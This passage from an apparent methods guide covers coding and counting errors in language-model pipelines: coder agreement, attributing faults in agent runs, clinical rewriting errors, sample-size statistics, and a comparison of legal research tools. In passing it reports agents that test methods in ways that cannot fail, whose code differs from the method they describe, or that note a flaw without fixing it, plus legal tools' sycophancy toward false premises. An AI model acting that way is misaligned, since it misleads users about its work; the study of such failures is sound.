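### Failures that leave no evidence

Better definitions help less when the failure is an omission. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, gave 100 scientific research tasks to each of eight agents and collected the code, data and reports from all 800 runs. They sorted the failures into 45 patterns. Three experts independently labelled 50 runs, revised the list of patterns and repeated the process until agreement reached a kappa of 0.85 in the fifth round.

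Some patterns leave evidence in the files. One agent's result file lacked two pairs of brackets, so the grading software could not read it, and anyone who opens the file can confirm that. Other patterns are about the agent's thinking, such as "frame-lock", which means sticking to a narrow set of hypotheses. If the agent never considered an alternative, the trace won't contain one. The coder has to imagine what a good researcher would have tried, and two experts may disagree about that.

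Fei and colleagues therefore have less confidence in one of their four broad categories, "cognitive depth and adaptability", which accounts for 27.6 per cent of the failures they counted. They report only an overall kappa, so readers cannot tell how much lower agreement was in that category.

The counts for all 800 runs give a rough indication. They come from a language model that applied the finished list and marked each failure either as established or as raised with reservations:

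| Pattern | Established | With reservations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tests a method in a way that cannot fail | 552 runs | 16 runs |
| The agent's code differs from the method it describes | 577 | 66 |
| The agent writes down a serious flaw but does not fix it | 660 | 31 |
| The agent reviews its own work without trying to refute it | 306 | 274 |
| The agent sticks to a narrow set of hypotheses | 184 | 309 |

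These doubts come from one model and may differ from disagreements between people. They still fit the explanation, because more of them concern the last two patterns, where the coder must judge what is missing. The third pattern is in the same low-confidence category, but the files contain both the agent's note about the flaw and its unchanged conclusion. A study should therefore report agreement for each pattern, since a broad category can mix firm codes with speculative ones.

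A codebook for pipeline errors can reduce disagreement by requiring coders to cite evidence. A second coder can check the note "The answer gives 4.2 million as final, but the second sentence of the 2024 record gives 3.8 million", but not "The model did not think about the date", which is a guess about a process. If a coder cannot cite a passage, a log entry or a gap in the context, the right code is "unclear".

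### Several defensible causes

Two experts can have clear categories and a full trace and still blame different steps, because they have different but reasonable ideas of what a correct run would have looked like. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) gives the example of a task that a team of agents could approach by searching the web or by writing code. One analyst expects a web search and so blames the decision to write code. Another accepts either approach and looks for a later mistake.

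To measure how often this happens, the researchers hired three specialists with five to more than ten years' experience in AI. Each had passed an interview and a practical test. They independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, giving a reason and a better action. The work took about 346 hours in total.

All three experts marked 16.2 per cent of the steps that at least one of them marked, exactly two marked 27.8 per cent, and only one marked the remaining 56.1 per cent. Pairs of experts disagreed in up to about 60 per cent of cases. That figure seems to exclude the steps that nobody marked, because the three shares imply that pairs disagreed on an average of 56 per cent of the marked steps. Including the many unmarked steps would make the rate much lower.

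In and colleagues use these results to criticise test sets that give each failure a single correct cause. Their main example is Who&When, the collection of 184 failed runs from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, with one decisive step marked in each run. A program that picks a different but reasonable step gets no credit. The criticism is fair and consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding that many failed runs contain a second, independent fault.

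The researchers also argue that language models seemed bad at finding faulty steps mainly because of such tests. In their own test, a model scores well if it gives its highest ranks to the steps that most experts marked. On the longer runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of 1, compared with 0.13 for random choices. But the runs, models and scoring method all differ from those in the earlier work, so this result cannot show how much of the improvement comes from allowing several causes.

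The disagreement may also overstate how many causes are defensible. The researchers deliberately gave the experts no guidance on which view to take. An expert with a low threshold for calling a step a mistake would mark more steps than the others, and anyone can overlook a mistake in a run of 33 steps, the average for the longer type. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, where the experts had to name one responsible step, alpha was 0.64 before discussion. The two studies use different measures, but a rule such as "choose the earliest uncorrected error" should remove some of the disagreement by settling which defensible answer counts. A study that uses such a rule should therefore say that other answers were possible.

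### Low agreement in clinical documentation

Clinical notes are also difficult to code because coders must decide how far a text can depart from its source before the difference counts as an error. In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists* (2026), Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite psychiatrists' notes in language that patients could understand. Three psychiatrists looked for errors in 20 of the rewritten notes. Their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.64, just below the usual lower limit of 0.67. After discussing their differences, they agreed on 134 errors.

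Speculation was the largest group, with 55 errors. One original note contained only "supportive conversation", and the model turned this into a compassionate conversation that addressed any concerns the patient may have had. A coder could call that speculation, emotional exaggeration or harmless padding. The researchers acknowledge that their categories for content and sentence structure overlap when the model turns short bullet points into full prose. They attribute the low alpha to the task's subjectivity and advise caution with the counts. The single alpha does not separate disagreements about whether a passage was wrong from disagreements about the type of error.

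Agreement was lower still in *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (2026), in which two physicians rated 80 discharge reports from rehabilitation hospitals on a scale from poor (0) to excellent (3). Their weighted kappa was 0.354, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.15 to 0.53. The physicians rated quality rather than causes of error, so this result is weak evidence of how well they would agree on causes. It does show the risk of combining several judgements in one score. The rating covered structure, accuracy, coherence, completeness and readability, so a well-organised report with one wrong date could get a high or a low grade depending on which of these the physician valued most.

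Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues called in a third expert only when two physicians' ratings differed by more than two points, which on this scale means that one rated a report poor and the other excellent. They then used the median of the three ratings. This procedure limits the effect of one extreme opinion but leaves smaller disagreements unexamined.

The same study usefully gave borderline claims their own category. In a separate check of ten reports, the researchers sorted 1,190 clinical phrases into those that the patient's notes supported, those that a clinician could reasonably infer from the notes, and those with no basis. The second group, which they called "deduction", held 234 phrases, more than twice as many as the 107 with no basis. If coders had been limited to "supported" and "unsupported", the unsupported share could have been anywhere from 9 to 29 per cent, depending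 on how they treated inferences.

A pipeline codebook needs a similar rule. If a record lists road work from the start of June to the end of October, it supports the inference "the work took five months" but not "the work was delayed by rain". Coders will still disagree about claims that fall between these two, but a "deduction" code at least makes it possible to count them.

### Settling on one code or keeping them all

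When coders disagree, the team can discuss each case until they settle on one code. This works well for correcting oversights, because a coder who missed a sentence in the context will usually change the code once someone points it out. Discussion also produces the single code per claim that a simple table of causes requires. But it can favour the more senior or more persistent coder, and the finished table doesn't show which cases were disputed.

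The other approach is to keep every coder's answer. In and colleagues rank the steps in each run by the share of experts who marked them as faulty, so a developer can start with those that all three marked. A step that only one expert marked stays on the list with a lower priority, but the ranking doesn't show whether that expert was wrong or the other two missed a real fault. The experts' written reasons can help with that if the team keeps them separate. In this study, a language model merged the reasons for each step into one explanation, which makes conflicts harder to see.

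Kim and colleagues based their results on the first set of judgements and used the second only to measure agreement. This takes little work and avoids inflating the agreement figure, but it leaves known disagreements unresolved.

What a single table of totals can hide is clear from the 60 wrong claims used earlier to calculate kappa. The two coders had identical totals for every cause, yet they gave different codes to 19 of the claims. Keeping both sets of codes gives a range for each cause:

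| Cause | Both coders chose it | At least one coder chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 18 (30%) | 26 (43%) |
| Interpretation | 14 (23%) | 32 (53%) |
| Generation | 9 (15%) | 21 (35%) |

For most teams, the best policy is to discuss disagreements only to find oversights. If one coder missed something in the records, the coders correct the code. If they read the same evidence differently, they keep both codes and mark the claim as disputed. A team that must publish one code per claim can apply a tie-breaking rule chosen in advance and report how many claims needed it.

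### What coders need to know

Coders cannot spot some errors without knowledge of the subject. In the psychiatric study, a note prescribed a drug with the abbreviation "n3", which is a package size in Germany. The model wrote that the patient should take the drug three times a day. Another note said "No suicidality", and the model wrote that the patient did not express any suicidal thoughts. To a psychiatrist, the original also rules out suicidal intentions and behaviour. A coder without medical training would probably have accepted both of the model's statements.

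To assign causes, a coder has to understand what a reranker does and what a log can omit, and few doctors or lawyers do. A team can divide the work, as Kim and colleagues did when they had students compare passages and facts and had doctors judge truth. A subject expert could decide which claims are wrong and which passage the model would have needed, and someone who knows the pipeline could then check whether that passage reached the model.

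Expertise does not guarantee agreement. The doctors agreed less on factuality than the students did on passages, because the doctors' question was harder. The specialists who marked faulty steps had years of experience but still disagreed on most of the steps they marked. An expert can often think of more ways to do a task properly, and so has more reasons to disagree with a colleague.

### What calibration can hide

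Coders nearly always agree more after practice and discussion, often called calibration, but the final agreement figure can be misleading. The kappa of 0.85 in the study of research agents came after five rounds of labelling and revision, apparently on the same 50 runs. By then the experts knew the runs and had adjusted the categories to fit them. The paper does not report agreement for the first four rounds. The figure shows that these three experts could come to agree on those runs. It is weaker evidence that other people would label new runs the same way.

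Coders can also reach agreement by adopting a convention for doubtful cases, even though the correct cause remains just as uncertain. A reader could learn that this had happened only from the notes of the discussion, so the team should keep them and write each new convention into the codebook.

A study should therefore report agreement before and after calibration, as Tan and colleagues did, and measure the post-calibration agreement on new items. A stronger test is to give the finished codebook to someone who took no part in the discussions. If the original coders reach a kappa of 0.85 with each other on new claims but the newcomer reaches only 0.60 with them, the team is probably relying on unwritten rules.

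## How many errors to code

If a team checks 200 answers and finds 20 per cent of them wrong, it can estimate the error rate from 200 answers but the share of errors due to each cause from only 40. The error rate is fairly certain, with a 95 per cent interval from 15 to 26 per cent. The share of errors that came from retrieval is much less certain.

A team has to read more outputs to find enough errors when the pipeline is more accurate. At an error rate of 5 per cent, it has to read about 800 answers to find 40 wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) checked 100 claims from biographies to see whether a model was less confident when it was wrong. Only five of the claims were false, and the paper rightly calls the result descriptive.

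### Choosing which errors to code

In the simplest design, the team draws outputs at random from all those it wants to describe, checks each one and codes every error it finds. If there are too many errors to code, it codes a random sample of them. The share of errors assigned to each cause then estimates that cause's share of the errors in all the outputs.

A team can also code every error in a fixed test set, which leaves no sampling uncertainty about that set. But most readers want to know how the pipeline will do on other questions, and for that purpose the set is a sample. Repeated runs can make the number of errors look larger than it is. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, studied a pipeline in which one model checked another's claims against heart-disease guidelines. They audited all 606 flags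 from the checker's first pass. The pipeline had run each question 12 times, three times under each of four search settings, so the 606 flags covered only 160 distinct claims. Genuine errors made up 47 per cent of the flags but 37 per cent of the distinct claims, because the checker tended to flag genuine errors more times than other claims.

A stratified sample makes sure that a small but important group of outputs is represented, but the team must weight the results by the size of each group. Masimov and colleagues did this to look for errors that their checker had missed. From 300 claims that the checker had accepted, a physician reviewed all 11 that a second model disputed and a random 89 of the other 289. Three of the 11 were wrong, and two of the 89. That is 5 per cent of the claims reviewed, but disputed claims made up 11 per cent of the review and less than 4 per cent of the 300.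 The weighted estimate is lower:

(289/300 × 2/89) + (11/300 × 3/11) = 3.2 per cent

Weighting works only if the team knows each output's chance of selection, which it doesn't when people pick outputs for being hard or interesting. *How often should I re-run error analysis on my production system?*, a guide for developers, recommends reading 10 to 20 traces a week, with a focus on outliers such as sessions with many retries. This is a good way to notice new faults. But users may retry most often after a failed search, and the sample would then overrepresent retrieval errors.

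Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, advise developers to read at least 30 traces themselves, then have an AI agent search the rest for likely cases of the failures they noted. They also advise counting the failures in each category at the end. Those counts partly reflect what the agent searched for, so they can't serve as rates. A team that also wants rates should code a separate random sample.

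Selection can also happen after sampling. Tan and colleagues excluded most of the failures they had collected, so their percentages describe only the clear-cut cases that remained.

### What 40 errors can show

Suppose 12 of the 40 errors, or 30 per cent, are retrieval errors. The textbook interval is 1.96 standard errors either way, which gives 16 to 44 per cent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such intervals on simulated data and found them too narrow for small samples. Even with 100 items, the 95 per cent interval contained the true value only 92.5 per cent of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval, among others, and so does Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, after further simulations with 15 to 100 items. For an observed share *p* of *n* errors, with *z* = 1.96, it is:

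[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 12 of 40 errors, the interval is (0.348 ± 0.150)/1.096, so retrieval could cause between 18 and 45 per cent of errors.

The textbook interval fails when a category does not appear. If none of the 40 errors is "source wrong", its standard error is zero, and the interval runs from 0 to 0. A better approach is to ask how common the category could be and still not appear in the sample. A category with a share *u* is missing from *n* independent errors with probability (1 − *u*)ⁿ, a fact that *CITE* (2026) uses to bound the probability of answers a model has not yet given. Setting this probability to 5 per cent with *n* = 40 gives *u* = 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7 per cent, so a category that never appeared could still account for about one error in 14. A quick approximation for *u* is 3/*n*.

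The next table gives both calculations for several sample sizes, assuming that 20 per cent of outputs are wrong and each has one error:

| Errors coded | Outputs to check | Interval if 30% are retrieval errors | Largest plausible share of a category seen 0 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 15–52% | 14% |
| 40 | 200 | 18–45% | 7% |
| 100 | 500 | 22–40% | 3% |
| 200 | 1,000 | 24–37% | 1.5% |
| 400 | 2,000 | 26–35% | 0.7% |

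Halving the width of the interval requires coding about four times as many errors. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. That limit is sensible for cause codes too, and a team with fewer errors should publish only the counts.

#### Comparing two systems

Comparing two systems takes more coded errors than estimating a share for one, because both shares are uncertain. Suppose 12 of 40 errors in one system come from retrieval and 20 of 40 in another. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/40 + 0.5 × 0.5/40), or 0.107. The 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 41 points. The hybrid score interval, which Bowyer and colleagues mention as better for small samples, combines the two Wilson intervals and gives −1 to 39.

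The two systems might have the same share of retrieval errors, or one might have far more, so it would be wrong to report that they don't differ. If the true shares are 30 and 50 per cent, a team needs about 93 errors from each system to have an 80 per cent chance of getting a confidence interval for the difference that excludes zero.

Giving both systems the same questions usually makes a comparison more precise, because each question's difficulty affects both. It helps little when comparing shares of errors, since the systems often fail on different questions and their errors don't form pairs. The team can instead compare how many questions led to a retrieval error in each system. Every question then gives a pair of yes-or-no results, and Arawjo recommends Bonett and Price's confidence interval for such pairs.

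### Several errors from one answer

These calculations all treat errors as independent. But if one failed search produces four wrong claims, a coder learns little more about the pipeline from all four than from the first.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if errors in the same answer are no more alike than errors in different answers, and 1 if they are identical. With *m* errors per answer, the design effect, as *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* defines it, is:

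1 + ρ(*m* − 1)

Dividing the number of errors by the design effect gives the number of independent errors that would be equally informative. For 40 errors from 10 answers, with a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.9, so the 40 errors are as informative as about 21 independent ones. The interval for a share of 30 per cent widens from 18–45 per cent to about 15–51 per cent.

The value of ρ depends on the data. In educational research, where the clusters are groups of students, most values lie between 0 and 0.2. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, found a much higher one. A small model answered each of 24,998 maths problems eight times, and software marked the answers. Its marking mistakes had a correlation of 0.53 within each set of eight, so eight answers to one problem gave as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin notes that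 part of the correlation may arise because some problems are harder than others. That matters for explaining the mistakes, but it doesn't change how much information is lost.

*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) reports almost no correlation between errors at different positions in a response. This suggests that one false claim does not lead to others, but it gives no reason to treat the causes of errors in one answer as independent. The researchers measured each claim against the average for its own response, which removes the differences between good and bad responses, and they looked at whether claims were wrong, not why.

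The best remedy is to code fewer errors per answer and include more answers. With ρ still at 0.3, 40 errors from 20 answers give as much information as about 31 independent errors, while 40 errors from 40 answers give as much as 40. However, if a team picks one error at random from each faulty answer, its shares describe faulty answers rather than wrong claims, because an answer with ten errors counts the same as an answer with one.

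Statistical corrections are less reliable with few answers. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for clusters still gave overly narrow intervals in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave accurate intervals at every sample size they tried.

### When coders choose the wrong cause

A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not of coding mistakes. Suppose coders recognise 80 per cent of true retrieval errors (their sensitivity) and wrongly assign 10 per cent of other errors to retrieval, so that their specificity is 90 per cent. If the true share of retrieval errors is *p*, the coders will on average report:

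0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*) = 0.1 + 0.7*p*

If coders recognise 80 per cent of retrieval errors and wrongly assign 10 per cent of other errors to retrieval, they will report a retrieval share of 31 per cent for a system where the true share is 30, and 52 per cent where it is 60. The reported gap is 21 points, while the true gap is 30. Each reported share equals 0.1 plus 0.7 times the true share, so the 0.1 cancels when one share is subtracted from the other, and every gap shrinks to 0.7 of its true size. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives the general rule that a difference shrinks by the factor sensitivity + specificity − 1, which here is 0.8 + 0.9 − 1.

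With these coders, false positives and false negatives cancel when the true share of a cause is one third. The coders underestimate larger shares and overestimate smaller ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same pattern for language models that grade answers. The distortion is worst for rare categories. If retrieval caused only 2 per cent of errors, the coders would report 11 per cent, and most of the errors with that code would have another cause. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) also finds that false positives dominate the bias for rare categories.

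#### Correcting the shares

If a team knows how often its coders make each mistake, it can reverse the calculation with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For 12 of 40 errors, this is (0.30 − 0.10)/0.70, or 29 per cent.

Correcting the estimate by dividing by 0.7 makes the interval 1.4 times as wide, so the team needs about twice as many errors for the same precision. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns that corrected estimates become unstable as the divisor approaches zero. Dividing by 0.2 would make the interval five times as wide.

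The team also has to estimate sensitivity and specificity, using errors whose cause it knows, such as ones it planted. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected share, θ:

Var(θ) = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)²*s*₀(1 − *s*₀)/*m*₀ + θ²*s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m*₁] / (*s*₀ + *s*₁ − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed share of *n* errors. The coders' sensitivity, *s*₁, is estimated from *m*₁ known retrieval errors, and their specificity, *s*₀, from *m*₀ known errors of other kinds. If the team tested its coders on 20 known retrieval errors and 20 known errors of other kinds, the standard error for the 12 of 40 is 0.13 and the interval runs from 3 to 54 per cent. The small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend widen the interval to 0 to 55 per cent.

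In this example, the correction moves the estimate by one point and doubles the width of the interval. Fiedler cites earlier work in epidemiology showing that a corrected share can be further from the truth on average than the raw one. For a share near one third, these coders' raw figure is the better estimate, and the team should report it with their sensitivity and specificity. Correction is more useful for very small or large shares and for differences between systems, provided the team has enough known errors to test the coders. In the example, uncertainty about specificity adds more to the variance than uncertainty about sensitivity does, so if the team adds test errors, most should have causes other than retrieval.

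Correcting a comparison also requires care, because coders may be more accurate on one system than on another. Suppose half the errors in both systems come from retrieval, but the second system has poorer logs, so coders recognise only 60 per cent of its retrieval errors. They will report 45 per cent for the first system and 35 for the second. Applying the first system's correction to both gives 50 and 36 per cent, which widens the gap from 10 points to 14 even though the true rates are equal. In a real case Fiedler found, two language models answered biology questions and other models graded them. The graders judged one model's answers much more accurately than the other's, and using the same correction for both produced a confident result in favour of the wrong model. A team should therefore test its coders separately on each system.

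No correction can help when coders hardly ever recognise a category. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an automatic judge that caught about a fifth of the kinds of fault in a company's agents. If such a judge flags 10 per cent of cases, the true rate could be anywhere from 29 to 56 per cent, depending on small changes in the assumed sensitivity and specificity. If it flags none, the correction formula can't estimate the true rate.

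### Reading until no new category appears

If the goal is to find the categories rather than estimate their shares, a small sample can suffice, because one clear example is enough to add a category to the list. A sample of unusual outputs may also be better than a random one. Interview researchers often stop at saturation, the point where new interviews bring up nothing new. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* notes that this rule is for finding themes, not for estimating how common they are, and that critics find it vague.

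Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, apply the rule to language models. They advise developers to read at least about 100 traces, and to continue until no new kinds of failure appear and the existing ones stop changing. The minimum applies to traces rather than errors, so if 20 per cent of 100 random traces contain an error, developers see only 20 errors. A cause behind one error in ten then has a 12 per cent chance of being missed. Searching for likely failures, as Husain and Shankar recommend, should turn up more errors but favours the kinds already known.

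A run of errors that produces no new category, such as the 36 records on which the OPPO team tested its list, is also weak evidence that the list is complete. A category that makes up 5 per cent of all errors has a 36 per cent chance of not appearing in a run of 20.

In *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Guest, Namey and Chen (2020) tested stopping rules on three sets of interviews that researchers had already coded. They drew 10,000 randomly ordered samples from each set and noted where each rule would have stopped. Stopping after two interviews in a row with no new code typically took 11 or 12 interviews, plus the two that added nothing. By then researchers would have found 87 per cent of the codes in two of the sets, but only 69 per cent in the third, where the people interviewed were more varied. Waiting for three such interviews in a row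 raised these figures to about 90 and 76 per cent. The true figures are probably lower, because even the full sets may not have contained every code.

Codes that appear late are mostly rare. In *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews*, Squire, Giombi and colleagues (2024) looked at five studies of 30 to 70 interviews. In each, 90 per cent of the codes had appeared after between 33 and 60 per cent of the interviews, but new ones kept appearing until at least 91 per cent of the interviews were done. About half of the late codes applied to only one interview. Reading until nothing new appears is therefore a fair way to find the common causes of error, but a team that needs to catch a rare and dangerous one should set its sample size in advance. It should not base that size on the number of interviews in such studies, because one interview can produce dozens of codes,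 while each error produces only one main cause.

There is little direct evidence on how quickly researchers stop finding new categories of language-model errors. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that published lists give the final number of categories but not how that number grew as researchers read more failures. Teams could easily report this growth by recording which error first led them to add each category.

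The number of categories seen exactly once is a better guide to when to stop than a run of familiar errors. The Good–Turing estimate, which OpenAI uses in its work on why models hallucinate, divides that number by the sample size. If three subcodes each appeared once among 40 errors, about 7.5 per cent of future errors will be of kinds not yet on the list. This figure is rough, because the mathematical guarantee that OpenAI quotes would allow a margin of more than 80 percentage points with 40 errors. But if many categories have a single example, the team should keep reading.

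### Sample sizes by purpose

The figures below assume that errors are independent, that 20 per cent of outputs are wrong, and that each wrong output contains one error. All rows except the last also assume that coders make no mistakes. If several errors come from each answer, the number of errors needed is the figure shown multiplied by the design effect.

| Purpose | Errors to code | Outputs to check |
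|---|---|---|
| Find a category that makes up 10% of errors (95% chance of seeing it) | 29 | 145 |
| Find a category that makes up 5% of errors | 59 | 295 |
| Find a category that makes up 2% of errors | 149 | 745 |
| Estimate any share to within about 10 points | 100 | 500 |
| Estimate any share to within about 5 points | 400 | 2,000 |
| Detect a difference between shares of 30% and 50% (80% chance) | 93 per system | 465 per system |
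| Detect a difference between shares of 30% and 40% | 356 per system | 1,780 per system |
| Detect a difference between 30% and 50% when coders have 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 188 per system | 940 per system |

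## Comparing systems by their errors

Suppose pipeline A answers 50 of 100 questions wrongly, 20 of them because of retrieval. Pipeline B answers 10 of the same questions wrongly, 6 of them because of retrieval. Retrieval therefore causes wrong answers to 20 per cent of the questions for A and 6 per cent for B. But it accounts for 40 per cent of A's errors and 60 per cent of B's, so a reader who saw only those shares would think B had the worse retrieval.

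The 40 and 60 per cent are shares of errors, and the 20 and 6 per cent are rates per answer. Shares add up to 100 per cent, so when one cause becomes rarer, the shares of the other causes rise even if those causes are as common as before. A team can use shares to decide what to repair next in one pipeline, but it needs rates to compare two pipelines or two versions of one.

### A repair that seemed to make the model worse

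When Leung and colleagues repaired their pipeline, its wrong answers fell from 832 to 534 out of 3,108. Dividing the count for each stage by the number of errors gives shares, and dividing it by the number of questions gives rates:

| Stage held responsible | Share of errors before | Share after | Rate per question before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting into passages | 28.7% | 16.5% | 7.7% | 2.8% |
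| Search | 31.5% | 24.3% | 8.4% | 4.2% |
| Reranking | 7.1% | 5.2% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| Writing the answer | 32.7% | 53.9% | 8.8% | 9.3% |
| All | 100% | 100% | 26.8% | 17.2% |

Judging by shares, writing errors went from a third of the problem to more than half. Their number hardly changed, from 272 to 288.

Even the small rise in the rate may be misleading, because the model had more chances to fail. Before the repair, 2,548 questions got through the earlier stages without a coded error, and the model answered 10.7 per cent of them wrongly. Afterwards, 2,862 got through and it answered 10.1 per cent wrongly, so by that measure it did slightly better.

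The counts by stage come from the automatic classifier, which assigns an error to the writing stage if more than half of the needed pieces of text reached the model. The repair sent the model more pieces, so the classifier may have moved some errors caused by a missing piece into the writing category.

Human labels are available only for the original pipeline, where people assigned 93 of 377 errors to writing and the classifier assigned 122. If the classifier's accuracy had stayed the same after the repair, the formula that corrects for coding mistakes would put writing errors at about 211 before the repair and 385 after it, a steep rise rather than no change. Nobody measured the classifier's accuracy on the repaired pipeline, so it is unknown whether writing errors rose, fell or stayed level.

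The fall in the total is much better supported. People checked 406 of the original answers that software had marked wrong and agreed that 377 were wrong.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues used hand coding to compare commercial products. They tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, two Thomson Reuters products (Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI), and GPT-4 without search. They released the study in 2024, and the *Journal of Empirical Legal Studies* published it in 2025. The figures below are from the 2024 version.

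The test had 202 questions:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions from practice bar exams
- 70 on law that differs between courts or had recently changed
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for the notable opinions of a judge who never existed
- 30 on simple facts, such as the year of a decision

The researchers preregistered the questions by filing them publicly before running the test. This prevented them from choosing questions they already knew a product would get wrong.

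#### How they coded the answers

Coders gave each answer one code for correctness and, if it was correct, another for whether its citations supported it. Answers that were true but only partly addressed the question counted as correct. The two codes produced three outcomes. An answer was "hallucinated" if it contained any false statement, however minor, or cited a source that did not support the answer. It was "incomplete" if the product refused, gave an irrelevant reply or left a key statement without a citation. Otherwise it was "accurate".

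Three people did the initial coding. A fourth then coded 48 answers, sampled across products and question types, using only the written instructions and without seeing the earlier codes. The fourth coder agreed with the initial coding on the outcome for 85.4 per cent of these answers, with a kappa of 0.77. With only 48 answers, the approximate 95 per cent interval for kappa is wide, from 0.61 to 0.93.

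| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% | 219 |
| Westlaw | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% | 350 |
| Practical Law | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% | 175 |

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43 per cent of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), an overview that reproduces the study's results.

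Lexis+ AI and Practical Law both hallucinated on 17 per cent of questions, but they are not equally reliable. Practical Law searches only articles by the company's own lawyers, not court decisions and statutes, and most of its replies were incomplete. Nearly half of its complete answers were hallucinated.

Longer answers explain part of Westlaw's high error rate. If Lexis+ AI wrote answers as long as Westlaw's and still made as many errors per word as it does now, its error rate among complete answers would rise from 21 to about 31 per cent. Westlaw's was 44 per cent, so more than half of the gap would remain. This estimate is rough because errors tend to cluster.

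#### The causes, as shares and as rates

Magesh and colleagues named four causes. "Naive retrieval" means the search missed the best sources. "Inapplicable authority" means the answer relied on a document that came from the wrong court, concerned the wrong statute or had since been overruled. "Reasoning error" covers simple mistakes of logic or fact, such as presenting a defendant's statement as the court's decision. "Sycophancy" means going along with a user's mistaken premise.

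An answer could have several causes, so the shares do not add up to 100 per cent. Multiplying each share by the product's hallucination rate gives the approximate number of affected answers per 100 questions:

| Cause | Lexis+ AI: share | Westlaw: share | Practical Law: share | Lexis+ AI: per 100 questions | Westlaw: per 100 questions | Practical Law: per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
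| Naive retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% | 8.0 | 6.6 | 5.8 |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% | 6.5 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% | 4.8 | 20.1 | 8.3 |
| Sycophancy | 6% | 0% | 3% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

*AI on Trial*, the researchers' own summary from Stanford HAI, gives Westlaw's hallucination rate as over 34 per cent instead of 33. The difference would barely change Westlaw's column.

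The rate of errors attributed to poor retrieval is 8.0 per 100 questions for Lexis+ AI and 6.6 for Westlaw. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about −4 to 6 points, so the two products' searches may have been equally good, even though poor retrieval accounts for more than twice as large a share of Lexis+ AI's errors as of Westlaw's. Inapplicable authority also accounts for a larger share of Lexis+ AI's errors, but its rate is slightly higher for Westlaw.

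For reasoning errors, Westlaw's share is about twice that of Lexis+ AI, but its rate is about four times as high, and the interval for the difference in rates is roughly 9 to 22 points. Westlaw often found relevant documents but described them incorrectly. For example, it reported the opposite of what the Supreme Court decided in *Robers v. United States*.

#### How far to trust the cause codes

The kappa of 0.77 applies only to the outcome. Magesh and colleagues report no agreement figure for the causes, and their published coding instructions cover correctness and citations but not causes. Another coder might therefore divide the errors among the causes differently, and the intervals above do not include that uncertainty.

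The researchers also lacked some of the evidence they needed, because each product displayed the documents it had found but not which parts the model had received. When asked about a deadline under a bankruptcy rule, Lexis+ AI cited a case about deadlines in tax court. The researchers could not tell whether the extract lacked the key information or the model failed to use it. "Inapplicable authority" is therefore closer to a symptom than a cause, since either a retrieval error or an interpretation error could produce it. The list also has no code for invented content, so it can't be used to measure how often a product made something up.

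Coders may have undercounted Westlaw's errors caused by inapplicable authority. Many of its answers stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the software added citations after writing the answer and left out any case that Westlaw's own system flagged as bad law. If so, coders would have found inapplicable authority harder to recognise in Westlaw's answers than in its competitors'.

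These results are for products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its assistant shortly after the test, and TaxProf Blog reports that Thomson Reuters said its internal tests showed lower rates for Westlaw. Internal tests are hard to compare with the study unless the company publishes its questions and its definition of a hallucination. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) still discusses the 2024 results but advises caution because the tested products appear to be older versions. The study is good evidence that these three products failed in different ways, but it does not show which one a lawyer should buy now.

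### Two ways of searching code

A comparison of two search designs had far more failures to code. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, asked 720 questions about 15 software projects written in Python. Four language models answered every question under both designs:

- With semantic search, an agent looked up pieces of code by meaning in an index that the researchers had built beforehand. It could also open files.
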